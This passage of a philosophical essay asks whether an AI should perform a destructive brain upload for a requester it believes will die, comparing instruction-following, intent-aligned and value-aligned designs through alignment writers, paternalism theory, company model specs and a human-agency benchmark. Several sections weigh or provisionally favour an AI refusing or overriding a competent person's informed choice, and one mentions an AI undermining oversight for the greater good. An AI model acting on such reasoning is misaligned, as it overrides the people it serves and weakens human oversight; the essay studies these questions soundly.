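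In his 2025 essay, Herd considers instruction-following harder to achieve than he first thought, though probably still easier than full value alignment. He also now thinks developers are more likely to try it, and he expects them to mix it with other aims. He says they train models, roughly, to predict text, follow instructions, refuse harmful requests and solve hard problems. A model trained this way might refuse Ana because "destroy my brain" resembles the requests it has learned to refuse, whatever she meant by it. Herd also expects that an AI with a lasting memory would reason about how its conflicting goals fit together and remember its conclusions, which makes it hard to predict which goal it would act on.

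### An error that no one can correct

Herd's argument relies on the principal being around to notice mistakes and give new instructions. If the AI is right that uploading will kill Ana, she won't be around to do that, and the emulation's report that the upload succeeded won't give anyone else a reason to change how the AI handles these requests. So although the chance to correct errors is a good reason to build an instruction-following AI, it doesn't justify uploading Ana.

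A defender of instruction-following can reply that people need to be able to correct an AI throughout its working life, but can't expect to undo everything it does. An AI that follows instructions will sometimes do irreversible things, such as demolishing a house, and it can take extra care with them. Herd suggests that a principal could tell the AI to check carefully before doing anything the principal might hate. For an upload, the AI could ask Ana to confirm twice, a month apart. Since she is healthy, the delay would do her little harm, and it would guard against a whim or a request made on a bad day. But the month would give her no new evidence about whether she would survive the upload, so the delay would not help if she was wrong about that.

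### Whether a warning supplies wisdom

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, commenting on Herd's 2024 essay, worried that there might be a "conservation law for wisdom". He doubts that telling an AI to be truthful will make people want to hear unwelcome truths if they don't already. He is concerned about questions that no quick and easy test can settle, such as which politician to elect. Whether Ana would survive uploading is an extreme case, because even a slow and difficult test would not settle it.

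Byrnes expects some of the trouble to start in training, because people may reward an AI for answers they like even when they have asked it for the truth. If many of the people who trained Ana's AI hoped to be uploaded themselves, it might tell her that she would be fine, and might even believe it. Ana has no other AI to go to, but a real requester might. Competition could then have a similar effect, since customers may prefer a company whose AI tells them what they want to hear.

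Users can also decide that an AI is reliable only on questions where someone can check its answers. Ana could trust the AI with every detail of the scan and ignore its opinion about whether she would survive. Byrnes concedes that this kind of mistrust wouldn't be crazy. Ana would have some grounds for it, because the AI has little evidence about who the emulation is that she doesn't also have. But her mistrust makes her confirmation less informative to the AI than it seems. She may have weighed the warning and rejected it, or she may have used her mistrust as a respectable excuse for not thinking about it.

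Herd replied that he was not imagining mass deployment. He assumes that a powerful AI will have a small group of principals who are reasonably intelligent and not too impulsive, and that everyone else will get limited versions. This does little to help Ana, who could be any member of the public. Even a very thoughtful principal could be wrong about uploading, given how much philosophers disagree about it. Byrnes thinks researchers should work on instruction-following and on giving AI good values at the same time.

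### How much "what I mean" includes

Other critics doubt that instruction-following is a separate target. A commenter on Herd's 2025 essay argues that doing what a principal means is doing what their values imply they mean, so perfect instruction-following may be equivalent to having those values. An AI built on this idea might reason that Ana values her life and would never mean to end it this way, so "upload me" doesn't cover a procedure that kills her. It would refuse and regard the refusal as following her instructions.

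Another commenter agreed that the phrase brings in the problems of value learning, or working out what people value, but added that a person's values can often be interpreted in conflicting ways. Someone who repeatedly tries and fails to quit smoking may really want to quit and keep relapsing, or may really want to smoke and be misguided in trying to quit. No single way of helping fits both. Some readings also give the AI far more initiative than others. An AI with a lot of initiative, when asked to fetch coffee, might rearrange the principal's life so that they slept better and no longer wanted coffee.

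*Intent alignment seems incoherent* takes the objection further, arguing that an AI that serves the spirit of a request must sometimes refuse the people it works for, because they may ask for something horrible by their own standards. The essay concludes that such an AI either fails in predictable ways or ends up close to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposed target based roughly on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Herd replied that he means only short-term intent, which is "pretty much following instructions as they were intended". He had already granted to the commenter on his own essay that getting a principal's meaning perfectly right would take a perfect understanding of their values. But he thinks the AI can do without perfection, because the principal can spell out what they mean and the AI can ask.

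Asking works well when the AI is unsure what Ana values. She can tell it whether she would still want the upload if it meant her death, so it doesn't need a theory of her values. Asking works less well when she and the AI disagree about the facts, because her answer to "Shall I go ahead?" depends on a belief that the AI thinks is false. The AI can take her at her word, or it can work out what she would say if she had the relevant true beliefs, which is her informed preference, and act on that. If it acts on her informed preference, it is no longer following her instructions in Herd's sense.

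### Rules for deployed models

AI companies publish rules for how their models should behave, and some of these rules cover choices that endanger only the user. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out what Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and it rejects "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness. Claude should consider what a user is asking for, what they ultimately want to achieve, their wellbeing, and their right to make decisions about their own life. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude should voice its concerns and then try to fix it the user's way.

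Under this last rule, as under Herd's check, the AI would warn Ana and then do as she asked. But a user who is wrong about a bug fix can usually repair the code the next day. Askell and colleagues also want Claude to care about users' long-term flourishing without being paternalistic, and they leave Claude to balance these considerations case by case. When being ethical conflicts with being helpful, Claude should generally put ethics first, which includes avoiding inappropriately harmful actions. A model that followed this guidance could warn Ana and comply, or it could refuse because it judged killing her too great a harm.

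OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) puts more weight on a "chain of command", which ranks instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI asks its models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. Models should also express uncertainty and give users the information they need to make their own informed decisions. This would favour warning Ana and letting her choose. But OpenAI also recognises that a model can do harm by simply following instructions, for example by telling a user how to self-harm. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, which discusses an earlier version, lists a rule against encouraging self-harm and another about trying to prevent imminent real-world harm. If the AI is right, uploading will kill Ana, but she isn't trying to harm herself, so a rule written for people in crisis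 doesn't obviously apply to her.

In August 2026 OpenAI updated the Spec again, with changes that clarify how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The AI believes Ana's request has such a premise, because she assumes that she will wake up as the emulation. But many philosophers would call her premise disputed rather than false, so a model would be overstating its case if it corrected her premise as it would correct a wrong date.

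OpenAI and Anthropic differ in emphasis, but neither wants pure instruction-following. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, describes the Spec as covering user freedom and safe behaviour as well as instructions. A commenter discussing *Claude's new constitution* nonetheless describes OpenAI's strategy as "just make the models obey orders" and contrasts it with Anthropic's attempt to give its models values. The commenter reports that some people prefer OpenAI's approach because an AI with long-term goals could decide it had to undermine human oversight for the greater good.

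### Whether current models warn and ask

Models do not always behave as their developers intend. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 25 language models support human agency, defined as a person's capacity to willfully shape their future by taking action. The benchmark measured six behaviours, using 500 simulated user messages for each. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote the messages and filtered out weak ones. OpenAI's o3 graded each response by deducting points from 10 for listed faults, and the researchers converted the averages to percentages.

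One of the behaviours, correcting misinformation, is close to what Ana needs from an AI that thinks she is wrong. Each message was an informative paragraph with one false claim and no request, so the model had to raise the error unprompted. The models averaged 39.6 percent, and those from xAI did best, at 50.6 percent. Models from the other developers typically neither mentioned the false claim nor repeated it as true, like the literal AI that uploads Ana without telling her what it believes. But the researchers could mark these claims as false, and a model that corrected all of them might still not comment on a disputed philosophical question.

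Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether models leave important decisions to the user. In the test messages, the user asked the model to make a major life decision for them, gave reasons why it should, such as stress, and said they would act on its answer. The average score was 39.2 percent but varied widely by developer: 59.5 percent for Anthropic, 42.5 for Google, 30.3 for Meta, 26.1 for OpenAI and 17.8 for xAI. Models typically hesitated, then recommended a course of action. Ana has already made up her mind, so this test is only weak evidence of whether a model would override her. It is more relevant to someone who is undecided about uploading and asks the AI to choose.

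Herd's check also depends on models asking questions when an instruction leaves out something important. On this measure, the average was only 24.2 percent, and 12 of the older models scored below 10 percent. Four of the newest models in the study, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, scored between 62.2 and 81.4 percent, so developers can evidently build models that ask. However, an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 66.9 percent, did worse after almost any addition to the message, even a request to be a helpful assistant.

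All of these scores come from single exchanges in English, and none of the models is newer than 2025. The grading is also open to question, because people disagree about what supports someone's agency. When 468 crowdworkers assessed 900 of the responses, the agreement between o3's scores and their average score was 0.583, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Agreement between individual crowdworkers was lower, at 0.320.

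## When the requester is wrong about what uploading does

If an instruction-following AI believes uploading kills, it tells Ana before obeying her. For an intent-aligned AI, the belief matters more because it affects which action would give her what she wants.

### Fred and the diamond

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there, but his helper knows it is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is for box B, which he would choose if he knew where the diamond was. Giving him box A would satisfy his literal request, but Yudkowsky doesn't think it would help him.

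In Ana's case, uploading corresponds to box A and continued life to the diamond. An instruction-following AI warns her and then uploads her as she asked. An intent-aligned AI is trying to keep her alive and believes uploading will kill her, so it has a reason not to comply. The two AIs understand her words equally well and have the same belief about uploading, but they have reason to act differently.

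Yudkowsky describes what goes wrong if Fred gets box A in four ways. Fred would be disappointed when he opened it. He would wish he had chosen box B. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" and picked A only because of a guess. And he would have picked B if he had known a simple fact.

The AI can't use disappointment or regret to test whether it should upload Ana, because the emulation will be happy whether or not Ana survives, and only a refusal would disappoint her. To find a reason to refuse, the AI would have to consider why Ana wants to be uploaded, or what she would choose if she knew the truth about uploading.

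Ana wants the upload because she wants to go on living, and she would say so if asked. But the AI has to infer what she would choose if she knew the truth about uploading. This kind of inference is easy for Fred's helper. As Yudkowsky points out, a Fred who knows where the diamond is differs so little from the real one that we just say Fred wants box B. An Ana who believed that uploading kills might differ a good deal from the real Ana, because she would have changed her mind about what sort of thing she is.

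The AI also has fewer ways to help than Fred's helper does. Yudkowsky's list includes opening the boxes so that Fred can look inside, and letting him make his own mistake so that he chooses more carefully next time. No trial upload would show Ana whether uploading would kill her, and if the AI is right, she would die and couldn't learn from her mistake.

### Mill's unsafe bridge

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others. He also thought an officer could seize a man who was about to step onto a bridge without knowing it was unsafe, if there was no time to warn him. Mill held that this would not really infringe the man's liberty, because liberty consists in doing what one desires, and the man does not desire to fall into the river.

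Mill thought that when harm is possible but not certain, only the man himself can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Others should therefore warn him but not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think properly.

The AI has plenty of time to warn Ana and is not certain that she will die, which suggests that it should only warn her. But Mill was thinking of someone who accepts that there is a danger and chooses to take the risk, and Ana denies that there is one. She is more like a man who hears the warning and replies that the inspectors are wrong and the bridge is sound. Mill's example does not cover this man. He still doesn't want to fall into the river, so Mill's reason for stopping him applies, but he has been warned, so the officer can't justify stopping him by a lack of time. The officer could test a real bridge by rolling a heavy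 barrel across it, but the AI has no such test to offer Ana.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg developed Mill's idea in *Harm to Self* (1986). He defended soft paternalism, which permits intervening for someone's good only when their choice is not fully voluntary, for example because they are mistaken about a fact. He rejected hard paternalism, which would override even an informed and voluntary choice.

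On Feinberg's account, a choice is fully voluntary when a competent person makes it without coercion, manipulation, ignorance or mistaken belief, and not in a state such as exhaustion or rage that temporarily distorts their judgement. Few choices meet this standard, so he asked whether a choice was voluntary enough for the purpose at hand. The graver and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice had to be. He also allowed temporary interference to find out whether a choice was voluntary, which would justify the AI in delaying the scan while it questioned Ana.

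Ana is competent and calm, and no one is pressuring or manipulating her, so the only possible defect in her choice is a mistaken belief. Feinberg's standard would be at its strictest because the possible harm is death, which is irreversible. If her belief that she will survive is the sort of mistake that makes a choice involuntary, refusing her is like turning back the man at the bridge. If it isn't, soft paternalism gives the AI no grounds to refuse.

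### Where the answer changes on Gabriel's list

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists the same six. The AI's answer to Ana changes more than once from the first to the last.

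An AI aligned with instructions does what Ana tells it, so it uploads her. Gabriel objects that this target can be too literal. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, and he got exactly that. Midas could see that his wish had gone wrong, but Ana won't be able to if uploading kills her.

Aligning an AI with expressed intentions is meant to make it do what people mean when their words don't quite match. Ana says almost exactly what she means, which is a destructive scan followed by an emulation, and the AI knows this. It should therefore probably still upload her, after a warning. Despite the name, this target is closer to instruction-following than to intent alignment in the sense used here. Gabriel adds that intentions can be irrational or misinformed, and the AI thinks Ana's is misinformed.

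Revealed preferences are the ones a person shows through their behaviour, and they don't give the AI a clear answer about whether to upload Ana. Suppose she has sold her flat and said goodbye to her doctor, which suggests that she prefers to be uploaded. But she has also given up smoking and always wears a seat belt, which suggests that she prefers to stay alive. Gabriel notes that many different sets of goals can explain the same behaviour. He also points out that behaviour is a reliable guide only to choices people face in real life, and no one has yet had to choose whether to upload.

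Ana's informed preferences are what she would want if she were rational and informed. An AI that follows them should not upload her, provided it is right that uploading would kill her and she wants to be uploaded only to survive. Fred's wish for the box with the diamond is between an expressed intention and an informed preference, because he already has the wish but his helper has to supply a fact before acting on it.

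An AI aligned with Ana's interests does what is objectively best for her. Gabriel lists health, security, autonomy and social relationships among the things that make a life go well, and he argues that such an AI would not assist in self-harm. Ana is healthy and may have many years left, so this AI would also refuse to upload her. It would refuse even if she agreed that uploading would kill her and wanted it anyway, whereas an AI that followed her informed preferences would then upload her.

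Finally, an AI aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as an individual or a society defines this. Gabriel favours this option partly because it can let the principal direct the AI within fixed limits. One of his examples is Mill's principle that people should be free to do as they like unless they harm someone else. Uploading Ana harms no one else, so an AI that followed only that principle would upload her. If it also accepted Mill's reasoning about the bridge, it might refuse.

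The phrase "what the principal wants" could mean several items on this list. An intent-aligned AI has a reason to refuse Ana only if her wants include the purpose behind her request, or what she would want if she knew more. It also has to assume that she is the one who is wrong, which is much easier to defend for diamonds than for personal identity.

### Whether Ana is like Fred

Fred agrees that the right box is the one with the diamond in it and only needs to know which one that is, so he will thank his helper as soon as someone opens the boxes. Ana, however, might understand every argument the AI has and still expect to wake up as the emulation. The AI couldn't then say that she would agree if she had the facts, because she would already have the same facts as the AI.

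To work out what an informed Ana would want, the AI has to decide what to inform her of. It could imagine her as she is, but believing that the emulation will be someone else. This imaginary Ana would refuse the upload, but only because the AI had given her its own conclusion. Or it could imagine her with all the arguments and as much time as she needed to think them over. This would be a better test of what Ana herself would want, but she might become more confident that she would survive. And if her own attitudes help determine who the emulation is, as Braddon-Mitchell and Miller proposed, there may be no truth independent of those attitudes for the AI to tell her.

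Yudkowsky uses "distance" for how hard it would be to explain a volition to the person as they are now. Fred's volition for box B is at a short distance, because he would readily agree once someone explained it. At a medium distance, a person would need a lot of education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At a long distance, they would find it incomprehensible. If the AI is right about uploading and Ana would eventually agree, its refusal is at a medium distance at best. There may also be what he calls "spread", meaning the AI can't predict a single outcome. For example, whether Ana agreed might depend on which argument she heard first.

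A volition can also be "muddled", or contradict itself. Yudkowsky imagines a Fred who refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. Ana would be muddled in this way if she said she didn't want an upload that would kill her, but refused to discuss what the AI should do if it thought the upload would. She would not be muddled if she said, "Go by my judgement about this, even if I turn out to be wrong." She also wants to decide for herself, and an intent-aligned AI can't ignore that just because it thinks she will decide badly.

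Under Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, an AI would work out the volition of humanity as a whole, not just Ana's, and act where people's wishes agreed. He wanted the AI to be cautious about predictions with a lot of distance or spread, but more willing to act on them to prevent something than to bring something about. This would favour refusing Ana, since a wiser Ana's warning to stop would count for more than her encouragement to go ahead. But the rule is less obviously cautious than it sounds, because if uploading does preserve her, she will die if the AI refuses for long enough.

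When one human is helping another, Yudkowsky thinks Fred's "I've heard the argument and I still disagree" settles the matter, because people are bad at predicting each other's volitions and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He does not apply this rule to very powerful systems. He imagines someone giving a wish-granting genie to a Fred who knows nothing about modern technology. The genie explains why a wish is dangerous, but Fred orders it to stop arguing, and it obeys. Yudkowsky sees little moral difference between killing Fred by giving him such a genie and shooting him.

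The genie behaves much like Herd's AI does when Ana confirms her request, so this is a serious objection to building an AI that warns and then obeys. The objection is most convincing when the requester won't listen or can't understand the warning, but Ana can understand the AI's argument and might even improve it. The AI's advantage over her is also less clear on personal identity than on questions it can settle with evidence, so Yudkowsky's worry about unreliable predictions still applies when the predictor is a machine.

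### Consent and rational belief

Some patients understand the medical facts but reject their doctor's view of what follows from them. Savulescu and Momeyer (1997), in *Should informed consent be based on rational beliefs?*, argue that such patients may need more than information. Doctors inform patients to respect their autonomy, and on this argument information supports autonomy by helping people hold true beliefs. But someone who reasons badly can have all the information and still believe something false, so the reason for informing patients is also a reason to help them think rationally.

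Savulescu and Momeyer think a choice can be autonomous without being rational. On their view, a man who knows exactly what smoking will do to his lungs can smoke autonomously, but someone who smokes because he irrationally believes that cigarettes are harmless is less autonomous. Ana's possible mistake is of the second kind, since she wants to stay alive and the AI thinks she is wrong about how to do so.

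Savulescu and Momeyer's main example is Jehovah's Witnesses who refuse life-saving blood transfusions. Bock (2012) explains in *Jehovah's Witnesses and autonomy* that Witnesses read the Bible as forbidding the consumption of blood, and that they expect to live forever if they obey God. Like Ana, they expect more life from a choice their adviser considers fatal. Savulescu and Momeyer call the Witnesses' beliefs irrational because they are inconsistent and do not respond to evidence. For example, they say that the literal reading ignores the Bible's historical context, and that refusing blood is inconsistent with drinking the "blood" of Jesus at communion.

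Their remedy is to help patients deliberate. A doctor who followed their advice would argue with a Witness instead of just recording the refusal. A later author, Cheng, goes further. According to the bioethics news site BioEdge, he concludes that respecting Witnesses' autonomy usually means giving them the transfusion. An AI that reasoned this way could refuse Ana and claim to be respecting her autonomy.

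Bock defends the Witnesses against both charges. They regard communion wine as a symbol, so drinking it does not conflict with refusing blood. He doubts that any evidence short of a message from God or the afterlife could show them to be wrong. He also thinks it can be reasonable to hold a belief firmly, as scientists do when they keep a good theory despite some anomalies. Refusing to listen to objections is different, and he agrees that a religious group gives us reason to doubt its rationality if it forbids its members to discuss their beliefs with outsiders.

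His broader objection is that no one has a fair standard of rationality for judging whether consent is valid. Any workable standard is likely to impose the dominant culture's metaphysics on everyone else, and many belief systems that we consider rational contain inconsistencies. He therefore thinks competence should be enough for valid consent. He also describes a narrower test by Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, under which a belief is irrational only if the evidence against it is overwhelming and almost anyone with similar knowledge and intelligence would find that obvious.

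Ana easily passes Culver and Gert's test, because many philosophers share her view of uploading and the evidence against it is not overwhelming. She may also satisfy Savulescu and Momeyer, who want consent to rest on rational beliefs, since a rational belief can be false. If she has read Chalmers, thought about the objections and decided that she would survive, her consent meets their standard even if the AI is right that uploading will kill her. Her consent would fail that standard if she expected to survive because she liked the clinic's brochure.

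One could also doubt that false beliefs make people less autonomous at all. Someone might spend ten years campaigning against a dam because he wrongly believes it will flood his village. He has made a mistake, but it seems odd to say that he was not running his own life. A defender of Savulescu and Momeyer could reply that the campaign did not give him what he wanted, which was to protect the village from a real danger. This reply gives the intent-aligned AI a possible reason not to upload Ana even if her choice is fully autonomous. The AI's task is to give her what she wants, and she could autonomously choose something that won't.

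The AI would need to be careful about how much understanding it required. According to *Misaligned hope and conviction in health care*, valid consent is usually thought to require that a patient act intentionally, without controlling influence, and with enough understanding of the relevant information. On what it calls a "thin view", a patient understands enough if she grasps certain separate facts, such as that an operation requires a general anaesthetic. Ana grasps that the scan will destroy her brain and that the AI expects her to die, so her consent is valid on the thin view. If the AI also required people to believe that uploading would kill them, no one who disagreed with it could consent.

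English courts face a similar problem when they decide whether patients have the mental capacity to make their own choices. *Mental Capacity Law, Autonomy, and Best Interests* criticises courts for sometimes treating an apparently irrational decision as evidence of incapacity, most clearly in cases of anorexia. It also suggests that a Jehovah's Witness who agreed to a transfusion would have her decision respected more readily than one who refused, even if the one who agreed would reject her decision on reflection. An AI could easily make the same mistake with Ana, accepting her decision at once if she cancelled the upload but continuing to look for signs that she hadn't understood if she confirmed it.

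The comparison with medicine has limits. A Witness is refusing a procedure, whereas Ana is requesting one. Patients can usually refuse an operation without having a right to demand one, so a doctor who respected every Witness's refusal could still decline to perform a procedure he thought would kill his patient. Bock also cites the concern that doctors are not qualified to judge religious beliefs, while a superintelligent AI may be much better qualified to judge arguments about identity. But a Witness can look for another surgeon, whereas Ana's AI, by refusing, would impose its view of identity on everyone who wanted to upload.

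### Four requesters

People who ask to be uploaded can have very different beliefs and aims. Suppose Ana, Ben, Clara and Dev each ask, hear the AI's warning and still want to go ahead.

Ben wants to live on as an emulation that remembers his late wife. He thinks the scanner will capture his memories of her, but this empirical belief is false because the scan in his case is imperfect. The AI has tested the scanner on trained mice, and their emulations remembered nothing from before the scan. Ben thinks human memories are more robust, but the AI has good evidence that they aren't.

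Ben's case is closest to Fred's. What he wants is clear, and the AI knows this procedure won't provide it and can show him why. An intent-aligned AI should refuse until it has a better scanner. A value-aligned AI would probably refuse too, because uploading him would be bad for his welfare and wouldn't give him what he was trying to choose. An instruction-following AI would show him the results and make sure he understood them, but would upload him if he still insisted.

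Ana accepts everything the AI says about the scan and the emulation, but not its conclusion that the emulation will be someone else. An intent-aligned AI can't decide whether to upload her just from the fact that she wants to survive, because she believes she will survive uploading. It has to decide whether to apply its own theory of survival or hers. If she has told it to use her judgement on this question, it has a good reason to upload her. If she has only said that she wants to live, it has a reason to refuse, which becomes stronger the more confident it is that uploading will kill her.

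A value-aligned AI has the same doubts about Ana's case, and it must also weigh her freedom against the chance of killing her. Provisionally, it should hold off, because she is healthy and can ask again later. But this verdict is much less secure than the one in Ben's case, and it would be weaker still if she were 95.

Clara agrees that uploading will kill her. She wants the emulation as a successor, someone with her knowledge who can finish her research and look after her disabled son for decades. She sees her death as a real loss but is willing to accept it. The AI has no false belief to correct, so her informed preference is the same as her actual one. Gabriel, following Hume, notes that a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while having any aim at all, including one that harms them. Some philosophers hold that rationality also rules out worthless aims, such as spending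 a lifetime counting blades of grass. Gabriel considers this idea too contested to build on, and providing for a son is not worthless anyway.

The instruction-following and intent-aligned AIs would therefore both upload Clara, but the intent-aligned AI should first ask whether she needs her successor now. If a scan near the end of her natural life would serve her son just as well, she could have most of what she wants without giving up the years before it. A value-aligned AI would ask the same question with more urgency. If she had a good reason not to wait, it should provisionally agree, because refusing an informed and voluntary choice would be hard paternalism. An AI that cared only about her interests, in Gabriel's sense, would probably still refuse.

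Dev thinks the AI may well be right that the emulation won't be him, but he has read Parfit and agrees that identity isn't what matters. He wants there to be someone who remembers his life and carries on his plans, and unlike Clara, he doesn't think he is giving anything up. All three AIs have reason to upload him. A value-aligned AI might still worry that death is bad for Dev whatever he thinks about it, but it would be relying on a disputed theory to protect him from something he doesn't regard as a loss.

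This assumes the AI's objection concerns identity. If it thinks the emulation will not be conscious, Dev's indifference to identity doesn't help, because he wants someone to have the experiences he would have had. He would then be in much the same position as Ana, who also wants something the AI believes the upload can't provide. Clara might be less affected, since an emulation that felt nothing could still finish her research, though she would probably not want to leave her son with one.

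The table assumes, for everyone except Ben, that the scan is perfect and the emulation will be conscious.

| Requester | Instruction-following AI | Intent-aligned AI | Value-aligned AI (provisional) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben** wrongly thinks the scan will keep his memories | Shows him the test results, then uploads him if he insists, because he has understood and confirmed the instruction | Refuses until the scanner works, because the upload would lose what he wants to keep | Refuses, because the upload would be bad for him and would not be what he is trying to choose |
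| **Ana** thinks the emulation will be her | Warns her, then uploads her if she confirms | Unsettled: has reason to refuse if it goes by its own theory of identity, and to comply if she wants it to go by hers | Holds off, because death is irreversible and she can ask again, but with little confidence |
| **Clara** accepts that she will die and wants a successor | Uploads her, because her instruction does not depend on surviving | Uploads her if a later scan would not serve her purpose | Uploads her if she has good reason not to wait, because her choice is informed and voluntary |
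| **Dev** does not care whether the emulation is him | Uploads him, because his instruction does not depend on identity | Uploads him, because he gets what he wants even if the AI is right | Uploads him, because he is informed and it is doubtful that he loses anything that matters |

A requester might also change position during the conversation. Suppose Ana runs out of replies to the AI's arguments and says, "Fine, then I don't care whether it's me." She may have been persuaded by Parfit's view, or she may just want the argument to end so that the scan can begin. Yudkowsky describes a man, Fred, who says he wants to kill Steve to protect other people, but an examination of his mind would show that he simply hates Steve and has rationalised it. A superintelligent AI might similarly be able to tell whether Ana's new indifference was sincere. An AI without that ability could wait a few weeks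 and ask her again. If she still didn't care whether the emulation was her, the AI could treat her request as it would treat Dev's. If she had gone back to expecting to wake up in the computer, the AI would know that she had never stopped wanting to survive.

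## Refusal by a value-aligned AI: paternalism and autonomy

Clara, who wants the emulation as a successor, agrees with the AI that uploading will kill her, so if the AI refuses, it can't claim to be saving her from a mistake about the facts. Suppose her doctors have also found a slow illness that will start to affect her memory in about two years, though she can expect ten fairly good years in all. She wants her successor to look after her son with everything she knows about him, and a later scan would capture less of it, so she has a good reason not to wait. She is competent, no one is pressuring her, and she has thought about her decision for months.

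If the AI refuses because it thinks she would be better off living out those ten years, it overrides her informed and voluntary choice for her own good, which is hard paternalism. Whether a value-aligned AI would do this depends on which good values it has.

### What different good values imply

An AI that put Clara's welfare first would probably refuse, because she would lose ten years of life and get nothing in exchange that she would be alive to enjoy. The answer is less clear if a person's life goes better when what she cares about most turns out well after her death, which philosophers dispute. An AI that cared equally about everyone's welfare might upload her, because the emulation would be a new person with decades ahead of it and her son would have a carer. But this reasoning depends little on Clara's consent, and it would also favour uploading a parent who had said no.

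An AI that put autonomy first would upload Clara once it was satisfied that she understood what she was asking for. An AI that cared about both welfare and autonomy would have to weigh them, and might upload her if she had two good years left but refuse if she had thirty. The phrase "good values" does not specify how its builders should balance the two.

Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that this kind of weighing can be disrespectful even when the person gets what they want. In his example, Bob has had a stroke and needs an operation to insert a feeding tube. He understands the risks and benefits and refuses. His doctor weighs his refusal against the other things that bear on his good, then tells him she has decided he should not have the operation because he doesn't want it. Bob could fairly object, "It was not your decision to make!"

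Groll compares Bob with Carl, who needs the same operation but is too confused to decide for himself. Someone else has to decide what is best for Carl, taking his objections into account. Those objections might outweigh everything else, for example if forcing the operation on him would be traumatic. Groll calls a will that outweighs other considerations in this way "substantially decisive". Bob's will should be "structurally decisive", meaning that the doctor should follow it without asking whether doing so is good for Bob.

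On this view, an AI that weighs Clara's freedom against the years she would lose treats her like Carl, even if it agrees to upload her. She might not care how it reached its answer, but if a new drug then promised her five more years, the AI might withdraw its agreement even though she hadn't changed her mind.

### Arguments for overruling an informed choice

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that an act or omission is paternalistic if it meets three conditions: it interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented, and the actor interferes only because they believe it will improve the person's welfare or otherwise promote the person's interests, values or good.

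Dworkin also distinguishes weak paternalism, which interferes only with the means people choose, from strong paternalism, which also interferes with mistaken or irrational ends. A weak paternalist may restrain a man who tries to jump out of a window because he believes he will float to the ground, but only a strong paternalist may restrain him if he jumps because he thinks it is important to be spontaneous. The AI thinks Ana has chosen a bad means of staying alive, so refusing her would at most be weak paternalism. Refusing Clara would be strong paternalism, because the AI would be objecting to how much of her life she is willing to give up for her son.

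Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, summarises the basic case for paternalism as the claim that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, there is no reason not to. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, builds on this to defend laws that force people to do what is good for them. For example, she would ban cigarettes and trans fats and limit how much debt a person could take on.

Conly imagines a man about to drink antifreeze because he thinks it is a sports drink. If he didn't believe her warning, she would pull his arm away, and she thinks letting him drink out of respect for his judgement would be cruel. She argues that many everyday situations are essentially the same. Psychology and behavioural economics show that we often reason badly about how to reach our own goals, which challenges the usual reason for respecting people's choices, that people are rational. Information does not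 always help. When she wrote, about 20 percent of American adults smoked despite decades of warnings, and she says smokers typically wish they had never started.

Conly also doubts that anyone can confine paternalism to special cases. Soft paternalists want to interfere only when people are uninformed or their choices are involuntary, but both conditions come in degrees. A motorcyclist may "sort of know" that riding without a helmet is dangerous without vividly imagining life after a brain injury. She concludes that the only real way to decide when to interfere is to weigh the benefits of interfering against the drawbacks. An AI could similarly argue that Clara knows she will lose ten years but has not really appreciated what they would be like.

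Even so, Conly's argument supports refusing Ana better than it supports refusing Clara. Conly wants to save people from errors that keep them from reaching their own goals, and uploading serves Clara's goals. To refuse Clara, the AI would have to claim that her goals are wrong, and the evidence that people reason poorly does not show that. If the AI doubted that Clara appreciated what she would lose, it could ask her to spend a month with people at later stages of her illness, and then respect her answer.

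Conly also does not think the wise should rule everyone else. All humans share the same weaknesses in reasoning, so she sees no justification for giving one group power over another, and she leaves paternalist laws to elected governments. A superintelligent AI might not share those weaknesses, so someone who accepted Conly's case for paternalism but did not want an AI to decide which people to save from themselves would need a different reason, such as citizens' ability to repeal a bad law.

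Dworkin describes two other ways to justify paternalism. The first is that it can protect a person's autonomy in the long run. Mill would not have let people sell themselves into slavery, because they would be using their freedom to give it up. Clara's death would also end all her future choices, but this reasoning would forbid every fatal choice, including a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of blood. The second is that we would all agree to the interference if we had suitable knowledge and motivation. For example, people who know they are prone to depression might agree to let others stop them from killing themselves until someone finds out whether they are depressed. They might also agree to let an AI make them wait before an upload. But it is hard to believe that everyone would agree to a permanent refusal, since many parents would want to be free to do what Clara is doing.

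### Arguments for leaving the choice to Clara

In *Paternalism*, an older paper with the same title as his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin identified two kinds of argument in Mill against paternalism. One is utilitarian, and Dworkin thought it could establish only a presumption against interfering. The other is based on the absolute value of free choice, but he thought it also allowed some paternalism.

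Utilitarian arguments against paternalism often rely on the claim that people are the best judges of their own interests. Pope, in a dissertation defending hard paternalism, lists this "best judge" argument among those he must answer. The argument is weak when applied to a superintelligent AI, which might predict Clara's next ten years much better than she could. If the only reason to leave the choice to her is that she will probably choose better, the AI may have no reason to leave it to her.

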